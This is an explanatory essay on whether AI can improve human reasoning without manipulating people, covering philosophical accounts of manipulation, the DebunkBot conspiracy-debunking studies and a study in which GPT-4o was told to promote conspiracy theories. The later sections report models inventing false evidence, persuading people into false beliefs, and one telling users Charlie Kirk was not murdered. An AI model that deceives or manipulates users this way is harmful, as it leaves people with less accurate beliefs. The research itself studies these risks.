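# Can AI improve human reasoning without manipulating people?

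## What counts as manipulation and what counts as better reasoning

Conversational AI systems answer questions, give advice and argue in ordinary language, which changes what people believe and how they decide. Researchers have tried to use this influence well by building systems that correct false beliefs, teach better habits of judgement or help divided groups deliberate, but the same abilities would also help someone defraud people. Whether AI can improve human reasoning without manipulating people is therefore a question for psychology as much as for ethics, and it can be read in two ways.

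Whether AI can improve human reasoning without manipulating people is partly a practical question about whether methods free of manipulation work. Perhaps many false beliefs rest on fear or loyalty, and evidence doesn't change them. There is also a moral question about whether an AI system must use only such methods even if others would work better. Suppose a frightening story corrects a dangerous mistake in twice as many people as a page of statistics does. An experiment can establish that ratio, but not which of the two a developer ought to use.

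Neither reading gets far without some idea of what manipulation is, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

### Four kinds of influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as trying to influence people by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercion narrows someone's options until the only sensible course is the one the coercer wants. Deception plants a false belief. In the paper's example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says the partner's mother is coming to visit.

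The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. Defining manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion would be too broad. It would include dressing smartly for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. If all such influence were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, almost no ordinary dealings between people would be permissible.

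### Five accounts and their counterexamples

According to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), the most popular account holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's reason. Taken literally, "bypass" fits subliminal advertising as films portray it, where a message flashes past and the viewer buys a drink without deliberating. Little in ordinary life works like that. A person who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it a good deal. If bypassing instead covers any influence that does not consist of reasons, the account would count a smile at the clerk or a pat on a colleague's shoulder as manipulation. It would also count graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which are a more serious counterexample because an emotional appeal can inform. A smoker may know the statistics and still not grasp how bad the disease is. Fear in proportion to the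 danger arguably leaves that smoker better placed to decide.

"Subvert" looks more promising. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, tries three versions of it and finds a case that escapes each.

- **Subverting reason as interfering with it.** Officials who frighten the public before introducing a security bill do this. But consider a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, when he could have said that 90 per cent do. He has stirred up nothing; he exploits a weakness that was already there.
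- **Subverting reason as stopping it from serving the person's own ends.** This covers the doctor. It does not cover James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques firmly believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James brings him the strongest arguments for atheism, Jacques thinks them through, and he kills himself. Given his own values, his reasoning worked perfectly.
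- **Subverting reason as steering the person away from what there is in fact good reason to do.** Now suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time, and prepares the ground by giving you nothing but sound arguments and sensible advice. The liar has to leave the country before the day comes. Everything you came to believe had good support, and you would still feel manipulated on finding the diary.

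Gorin concludes that good reasons and sound arguments can be used to manipulate. If so, an AI system could use only true premises and valid inferences and still manipulate people. An ulterior motive cannot fully explain what makes this manipulation, though. Cohen imagines David, who hopes that Dina's friend will come to a party. If Dina asks him whether she should go and he truthfully mentions some useful people who will be there, Cohen sees no manipulation. Cohen does see manipulation if David seeks Dina out to tell her the same facts, knowing that she is fond of him. David has the same motive in both cases, but they differ in who started the conversation and what else is at stake in it. Gorin offers no formula that identifies this difference.

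In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards: beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Deception is then one kind of trickery among several. The account handles emotional appeals well because it classifies them by whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position for deciding. Showing someone an honest picture of a diseased lung is therefore not manipulative, but exaggerating the danger to scare them is. Nagging is a counterexample, since a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times can seem manipulative without tricking anyone. Noggle has since widened the account to include pressure, which he argues works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and so also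 leads them into a mistake. This may not be true of all pressure, since giving in to the fortieth request may be quite sensible.

Others treat pressure as the mark of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on informed consent in 1986, describe a physician who lets it show that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Iago is a counterexample, because he ruins Othello with insinuations and a dropped handkerchief without pressing him to do anything. But most writers on pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Some therefore combine the accounts, so that meeting any one of them is enough. AI researchers have done the same, and a 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues on language agents counts bypassing reason, trickery and pressure as manipulation. *Ethics of generative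 AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that such a list produces the false positives of every item on it. It also gives designers no single thing to fix, since a disclaimer may remedy concealment but do nothing about pressure.

Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. By this definition, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", though perhaps justified.

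The standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden comes from Anne Barnhill, and Klenk uses it in *(Online) Manipulation*. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing, feels dreadful and cancels. Susser and his co-authors suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed, but this father is not trying to hide anything. Klenk also gives an objection that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices, so the way to prevent it would seem to be for targets to become more alert, when it ought to be for influencers to behave better.

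Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if two things hold:

1. they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. they disregard whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator who is careless in Klenk's sense may plan with great care, but doesn't care whether the other person comes to see any reasons. This account handles Gorin's cases, because James would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better. It also implies that parents are manipulating small children when they get them into their coats by turning it into a race, and that well-meaning officials are manipulating people when they set helpful defaults. Klenk accepts this because his definition doesn't require manipulation to be wrong. Cohen offers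 a harder case. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice, sincerely and for the right reason, but she has a compulsion to do the opposite of whatever he does. So he hides his plan to follow the advice himself, and speaks in a flat voice. Cohen uses the example against Gorin, but it seems to be a problem for Klenk too, because Michael controls his tone so that Rachel will consider the reasons, and he still looks manipulative.

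### One false belief, five messages

Suppose a user has stopped taking a blood-pressure tablet because she believes that it destroys the kidneys, and suppose that the belief is false. An AI assistant has the task of correcting it. It could send

- (a) the results of the trials, with kidney damage equally rare among patients on the tablet and patients on a dummy pill;
- (b) a vivid and true story about a man who stopped his tablets and had a stroke;
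- (c) flattery, to the effect that someone as sharp as she is will surely see through the rumour;
- (d) only the favourable facts, leaving out that the tablet gives some patients a lasting cough;
- (e) a page on which "renew my prescription" is already ticked.

The table applies the five accounts, with "bypassing reason" in its broader sense of influence by something other than reasons.

| Message | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
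|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Trial data | No | No | No | No | Depends on why the system chose it |
| (b) Vivid true story | Depends on whether apt emotion counts as reasoning | No, if the fear fits the risk | No | No, if its purpose is plain | Depends on why the system chose it |
| (c) Flattery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless she sees through it | Yes |
| (d) Favourable facts only | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the system selected them for effect alone |
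| (e) Right choice as default | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the page explains it | Yes |

Trial data is the safest choice, but sending it would still be manipulation on Klenk's definition if the system had tried a hundred messages on people like this user and chosen the data only because it scored best. This is so even though the user reads the same words that an honest doctor would have sent. People disagree about the story in (b) because some allow a degree of non-rational influence and others allow none. Message (d) contains no false statement and offers only reasons, so it is not manipulation on the bypassing account, yet it leaves the user with too rosy a picture, which philosophers call paltering. The default in (e) does not address her belief. She may renew the prescription and still think that the tablets are poison, which is one reason why nudges of this sort are a doubtful way to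 improve reasoning, whether or not they are ethical.

Given how much these verdicts differ, Barnhill's advice seems sensible. She argues that, for practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Cohen goes further and holds that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only a cluster of features that clear cases share to varying degrees.

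### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most of these accounts define manipulation partly by what the manipulator intends, and it is controversial whether a language model intends anything. One could conclude that such systems never manipulate, but that would be odd if their messages affect users just as a human manipulator's would. Other options are to drop the requirement of intent, to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or to blame designers for taking too little care.

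Klenk (2024) defines carelessness in terms of function. The "watch next video" prompt on a video site functions to keep people watching, not to show them reasons, so it counts as manipulative whether or not anybody meant it to be. Similarly, a website owner who plans no trickery may let software test page designs and automatically install the winner, which may be one that makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription. Klenk admits that this definition could make every generative AI system manipulative by nature, which would make the label useless. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A large gap would be a sign of manipulation. Nobody has yet turned this into a reliable procedure, and it requires a view on what revealing reasons would look like in each case.

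Another approach is to define manipulation by features of the output. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an output manipulative if it is likely to change a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. An evaluator can apply this definition without determining what goes on inside the model. Its weakness is that the text alone may not show whether an output is manipulative. In Klenk's example, "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation, so an evaluator also needs the context.

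A middle way draws on *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), which separates falsehoods that a model produces at random from what it calls strategic deception, where a model that can give true answers gives misleading ones when its rewards or instructions favour them. The difference could be tested by changing the incentive and seeing whether the misleading output goes away. Such a test does not show that the model has intentions. That may not matter much for protecting users, but it matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, and Jones and Bergen leave that question open.

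### Whether manipulation for someone's good is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who could trick a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. There are two milder views. On the first, manipulation always counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. On the second, there is only a presumption against manipulation, which sometimes lapses altogether, as it does for a feint in football. If an honest method were also available, the interrogator would have a reason to prefer it on the first view, but might have none on the second.

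The best case for permitting some manipulation is when it helps people do what they want on reflection. For example, a woman has decided, after long thought, to leave an abusive partner, and a friend uses a manipulative trick to stop her from going back. Gorin describes a doctor who frames the options so that a severely depressed patient can make the choice that fits her own considered judgement, and he thinks this is not even slightly wrong.

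Massimo Renzo objects that even well-meant manipulation imposes a goal on people, because it takes away their freedom to decide whether and how to pursue their own good. Many writers put the objection in terms of autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices through their own reflection. Susser and his co-authors say that manipulation disrupts our capacity for "self-authorship". *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that manipulation does not do this by definition, since people can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy is an empirical question.

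The friend in the example knows the woman and acts once, whereas an AI system allowed to manipulate people for good would deal with strangers. El-Sayed and colleagues note that AI systems can adjust their tactics to each reply, can work by small steps over long conversations, and mostly operate with no human reviewing what they write. These differences seem a good reason to hold AI to a stricter rule than friends, even for someone who thinks the benefits of manipulation can outweigh the wrong. And if open argument works about as well as manipulation, there is little justification for manipulating people even for good ends.

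### Three things that might improve

"Better reasoning" can mean more accurate beliefs, better thinking habits or sounder group deliberation, and a gain in one need not bring the others.

Accuracy is the easiest to measure. Researchers ask people how likely various statements are to be true, before and after an intervention, and compare the answers with the best available evidence. Asking again some weeks later shows whether any change lasted. Accuracy includes calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a patient reads ten statements about medicines and says she is 90 per cent sure that each is true. If she is well calibrated, about nine will be true. If only six are, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

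A common measure that reflects both knowledge and calibration is the Brier score. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it and averages over all the statements, so that lower is better. The patient scores

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33,

which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering "50 per cent" every time. Had she said 60 per cent throughout, she would have scored

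(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

and been perfectly calibrated, without knowing anything more about medicines. Somebody who could tell the six true statements from the four false ones with certainty would score 0. Calibration is thus worth having but is no substitute for knowledge. It also catches something that a simple before-and-after comparison misses. The message with only the favourable facts might correct the user's belief about her kidneys and leave her 95 per cent sure that the tablet has no drawbacks. A study that asked only about kidneys would record a success.

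Thinking habits affect how people handle the next problem without an assistant's help. Researchers usually measure these habits with problems on which people often make a known error, such as looking only for evidence that fits what they already think. They compare people who had the training with people who did not, ideally on unfamiliar material and after a delay. Scores from when the AI is still helping are a poor measure of habits because they combine the person's skill with the tool's.

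Deliberation quality is a property of a group. Members may disagree about values as well as facts, so there is often no correct answer to check against, and researchers look at the process instead. They score transcripts for whether speakers give reasons and respond to objections. They ask participants whether they can state the other side's case and whether they felt heard, and they check whether a joint statement reflects the minority's concerns. Many studies also record how far opinions converge, but convergence alone is weak evidence of good deliberation because it can also happen when quieter members give up.

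## DebunkBot: changing conspiracy beliefs with evidence

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether evidence alone can make beliefs more accurate. Psychologists have often traced them to needs such as feeling in control or unique, and facts should hardly change a belief that serves such a need. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected a simpler reason why earlier corrections had done so little. Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory and differ in what convinced them, so a standard rebuttal misses most of what they would want answered. The researchers' chatbot, DebunkBot, uses a language model, which can reply to the particular evidence each person gives.

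### The 2024 experiments

The researchers ran two experiments with paid American volunteers whom they recruited online. The procedure was almost the same in both.

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had led them to believe it.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers left anyone below 50 out of the analysis.
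3. Chance decided whether a participant would discuss the theory with the model or, as a control, talk to it about something else, such as cats and dogs.
4. In the treatment group the model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to give the theory up. They exchanged messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
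5. Participants rated the same sentence again. Those in the first experiment did so once more after 10 days and after two months.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 per cent in the treatment group and by 1 per cent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. The difference in the second experiment was 12.3 points. A fall of 21 per cent takes someone who was 80 per cent sure of a false theory down to about 63 per cent. That person's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.40, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering "50 per cent". Just over a quarter of the treated participants in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still did not lean towards rejecting their theory.

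Belief ratings two months later were not significantly different from those straight after the conversation. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their old beliefs, a difference of 12.7 points would remain. People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

To check whether the model had persuaded people with falsehoods, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Among the 1.2 per cent of participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra drug experiments, belief did not detectably fall.

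The journal *Science* published the study with a sample of 2,190 and later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 reduce the sample to 2,044 but still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent, which was still present after two months. The more detailed figures above come from the uncorrected analysis and may change slightly. The main result seems safe, partly because the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it in two experiments, as he told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

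It is less clear whether these conversations were free of manipulation. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers presented it as neutral and did not say it would try to change their minds. Susser and his co-authors consider a concealed aim one of the marks of manipulation. The researchers also instructed the model to persuade, which left it free to use flattery or emotional stories alongside the evidence. If either of these changed participants' minds, the study would be weak evidence that open argument can do so.

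### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which part of the conversation mattered. They assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers (1,297 in an earlier version of the paper) to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4, seven of which each changed one thing.

| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Did belief fall about as much? |
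|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; a close copy of the 2024 treatment | 333 | (the comparison) |
| Overt | They told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | Yes |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 131 | Yes |
| Just-the-Facts | They told the model to inform and not to persuade | 127 | Yes |
| Concise | They told the model to be brief, which roughly halved its replies | 137 | Yes |
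| No Facts | They told the model to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 129 | No, far less |
| Abstracted Summary | They left the person's own evidence out of the sentence to be rated | 164 | Yes |
| Belief-First Rating | They took the first rating before asking for evidence | 137 | Yes |

The Overt version is the most relevant to manipulation. People still changed their minds when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them, so the original result did not depend on hiding that aim. It did not depend on the AI having that aim either, since the effect persisted under the Just-the-Facts instruction, which told the model only to inform. This matters for Klenk's account, on which a persuader manipulates by not caring whether the method reveals reasons. A developer who wants to satisfy Klenk could use the Just-the-Facts instruction and apparently lose little of the effect.

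The No Facts version removed the evidence and kept almost everything else. The model still told people that their theory was false, and it could be as warm or eloquent as before. This non-rational influence was a poor substitute for evidence. An earlier version of *Just the facts* reported no effect in this group, while the 2026 version reports a much smaller effect than with evidence.

The size of the groups limits what we can conclude from the other rows. The researchers chose group sizes that gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. With a group of 130, they could easily miss a reduction of a fifth. We can therefore conclude that concealment was not responsible for most of the effect, but not that it contributed nothing. The Concise version is also limited because it controlled the length of the replies but not their information density, the number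 of checkable claims packed into them.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. This worked too, which makes it unlikely that the AI succeeds by wearing people down over several rounds.

Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion but are weaker. The researchers had language models score each conversation for 16 tactics, including presenting conflicting evidence, building rapport and telling stories. In the earlier version of the paper, tactics based on reasoning were the only significant mediator, meaning only their use statistically accounted for the change in belief. But the model chose its tactics in each conversation, so they may have varied with the person it was talking to. Participants who felt persuaded also mostly credited the evidence, but people are not always good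 judges of what persuaded them.

People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to let evidence count against one's own views, changed their beliefs more. We would expect this if the method engages people's judgement, because a trick that bypasses judgement should not work best on those most willing to use it. However, this result comes from the first 2024 experiment, where participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after talking to the AI, so some may have scored as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

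### Other messengers and harder theories

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept the evidence because they think of computers as impartial. They told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert, though everyone talked to an AI. They found no significant difference between the two groups, so deceiving people into thinking the AI was human gained nothing. The experiment does not rule out deference, because people also defer to human experts. The No Facts result is better evidence against deference, because there the AI gave the same verdict with the same authority but changed people's beliefs much less.

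Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, which suggests that the AI label may still make them slightly less persuasive. Suspected political bias reduces persuasion more clearly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants given the strongest treatment rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. Telling people that an AI is meant to change their minds is evidently different from giving them reason to think it is politically biased.

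Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after a debunking conversation with the AI than after a conversation about working from home. A third group read only a warning that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it, and the AI conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this warning did. If participants had merely been trying to please the researchers, the warning should have worked nearly as well. Among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, the AI conversation also raised their rating of Jews by about 7 points on a 100-point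 scale, though ratings did not change significantly across the whole sample.

The effect faded more in this study than in the 2024 one. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of the original change remained about a month later. Average belief in the treated group fell from 82 to 67 and then rose only to 70, but belief in the control group also fell in the meantime. People selected for giving a high rating tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between, so the chatbot did not cause all of the lasting fall.

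*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI conversations can lower belief when there is hardly any evidence to offer. One experiment, with 472 believers, ran within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Another, with 1,042, ran within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with Google's Gemini lowered belief by about 7 points in each, roughly half the effect for older theories. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts. It asked more questions and more often urged people to wait before drawing conclusions, which is arguably the right advice for anyone in that position.

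A fixed list of 15 checked facts did much worse than the conversations. A single tailored message had worked well in *Just the Facts*, so evidence seems to work best when it answers the person's own reasons. This kind of tailoring differs from playing on someone's identity, which some evidence suggests adds little. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between arguments tailored to information and arguments tailored to values among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud.

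The Kirk experiment also showed that a model correcting people's beliefs about the news can be more mistaken than they are. In 34 conversations, the model told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

### A better belief or better reasoning?

The findings so far show that people became somewhat less confident in false theories, largely in response to evidence. Rational persuasion therefore made their beliefs more accurate, but the findings don't show whether they also became better at thinking.

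One reason to hope so is that the effect spread to theories participants hadn't discussed. In the first 2024 experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the ones a person had accepted at the outset fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, and the groups still differed by 5.3 points after two months. People who learn that a suspicious-looking detail can have a dull explanation may well apply that lesson to other theories. But the results would look the same if people had simply grown warier of anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory, which would not be entirely good because some conspiracies are real.

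Results were less consistent in the studies of unfolding events. Two months after the first Trump shooting, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Participants who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the treated group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

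A more telling test is whether people can judge new material alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. They discussed news items, each a headline with a picture, with a chatbot whose instructions were adapted from DebunkBot's. Accuracy rose by 21 per cent while the AI was helping. On new items without help, it was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, and each unaided test had only four new items. Spotting a fabricated picture is also a different skill from weighing the case for a conspiracy theory. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people learn good judgement by watching an AI exercise it.

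A rating taken two months later shows that the change was more than a passing mood or a wish to please the AI. Costello and colleagues read it as a sign that people had thought the arguments through, since psychologists generally find that attitudes formed by careful thought last longer than those formed from superficial cues. That is reasonable, but people can also hold on for years to a fact they took on trust from an encyclopaedia. The rating doesn't show whether participants remembered the arguments, could explain them to a sceptical friend, or would keep their new view after watching a persuasive video for the other side. Nobody in the 2024 experiments had time to check much of what the AI told them. Participants who had more trust in AI and in institutions changed their beliefs more, as one would expect if part of the change rested on trust.

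Another reason for caution is that a model instructed to argue for conspiracy theories can increase belief in them, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). People respond to what looks like good evidence, so whether their beliefs become more accurate depends largely on whether the evidence is good. The most plausible reading is that DebunkBot gets people to reason about one question with better evidence than they had before, which is useful but isn't a lasting improvement in how they think.

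### When nobody asked to be persuaded

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argues that offering someone true and relevant reasons can be disrespectful. For example, a man has just started to wonder whether he should leave his job, and his sister sends him a long, fair and well-argued email about why he should stay. The email contains only reasons, but she may have written it because she doubts that he can find or weigh them for himself, it conveys that doubt, and it arrives before he has had a chance to think. Tsai holds that rational persuasion with these features can be paternalistic, though it may still be justified overall.

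Some of this applies to DebunkBot, since people who use a bot to correct conspiracy theorists presumably do think that the theorists have weighed the evidence badly. The complaint about timing applies less well, because believers have usually had time to consider their theory, and the procedure begins by asking for their reasons. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna mentions a related worry that the force of an argument is hard to separate from the power of whoever presents it. A believer is at a large disadvantage against a model that can produce a fluent answer on any theory within seconds, even if everything in the answer is true.

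Other philosophers defend epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiries without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the idea in 1991, pointed out that courts already do this. They often keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury, on the grounds that jurors would give them too much weight. If withholding true information for the sake of accuracy can be right, supplying it should be easier to justify. The comparison is imperfect, since jurors have taken on a public duty that people who post conspiracy theories have not.

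In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people overrate their own judgement, so those who most need correcting are the least likely to seek it. Costello and colleagues similarly concede that many entrenched believers are unlikely to choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. But Ahlstrom-Vij would justify interfering only if the evidence indicates that everyone affected will end up with more accurate beliefs. An average fall in belief of 20 per cent is not enough to show that. We would also want to know what happens to people whose theory is true, or whose chatbot is wrong about this week's news.

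Two other replies don't require accepting paternalism. False beliefs about vaccines or elections can hurt other people, and preventing harm to others is not paternalistic. It may also be more insulting to assume that argument can't persuade believers than to argue with them. Both points have some merit, but neither is a reason for an AI system to hide what it is doing.

If people in the Overt version change their minds even when they know what the AI is for, the method can still work after asking permission. But those participants had already agreed to take part in a paid study. The main drawback of asking is likely to be that many people will say no, and the experiments do not measure how many would.

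How such systems reach people therefore matters. Anyone can visit the DebunkBot website and start an argument, which raises little difficulty. In Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello also suggests using it when somebody else is saying something doubtful, which is closer to Tsai's case. In May 2026 Rand said in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* that debunking bots would soon come to X and Facebook, where other readers would see the reply as well as the person who wrote the post. The reply may be no more intrusive for those readers than a letter to a newspaper, but the person who wrote the post would be corrected in public without having asked, and some of the effect could come from embarrassment. The experiments all took place in private, so they do not show how large that part would be. A bot that offered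 to discuss the claim privately, and said beforehand that it would argue against it, would avoid most of this problem, though it would reach fewer of the people it was built for.

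## Arguing for and against conspiracy theories under a rule to tell the truth

DebunkBot lowered belief in conspiracy theories with claims that were almost all accurate, but the researchers had chosen which side it would take. Anyone could instruct a similar model to argue for conspiracy theories instead. If people respond only to good evidence, that model should be less persuasive, because most conspiracy theories are false and have less good evidence to support them. It should do about as well as DebunkBot did if people respond to anything that looks like evidence.

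In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The procedure resembled DebunkBot's, except that participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed the model, at random, to argue for or against it. Recruiting people who were unsure made the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a rise in belief nearly always made someone less accurate.

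### Equal effects in both directions

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. The instructions in both allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third also used the ordinary version but added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims while arguing for the assigned side.

| Model | People | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
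|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the truth constraint, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards rarely prevented this, and the ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. People can't easily check a dozen factual claims in the middle of a conversation or tell invented details from real ones.

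One result suggested an advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for the theory. The scale may explain part of this difference, because ratings started at 55 on average and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

Participants' opinions of the model did not protect them from being misled. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking model), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. They thought the two were about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. A developer choosing between the two models by these ratings would have kept the misleading one. But when Costello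 and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations where the model argued as instructed, the debunking model scored higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

People who trusted AI more at the outset changed their beliefs more, whether the AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Their trust made them easier to persuade but no better at telling good arguments from bad. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and age and politics made no reliable difference.

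### Why the truth constraint helped

Under the truth constraint, debunking worked about as well as before, but promotion lost nearly two thirds of its effect. There were two causes.

In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where the model was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't do so. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model had often started to set out accurate facts and then argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

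The other was that its arguments became weaker. When the constrained model argued for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of what the same model achieved without the constraint, or about 7.6 points instead of 11.9. The reversals account for the rest of the drop to 4.6. On these figures, weaker arguments explain a little over half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to the reversals. This matters because a more obedient model might never switch sides, and the truth constraint would then protect people less.

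It is less clear why the arguments became weaker. The model could no longer invent evidence, but most of its persuasiveness may not have depended on doing so. In the first two experiments, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below the average. Perhaps these conversations were accurate because they concerned theories with some real evidence behind them. The truth constraint also covered logical accuracy, which may have made the model less likely to infer a secret plot from a suspicious detail.

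### Refusals, corrections and what people would post

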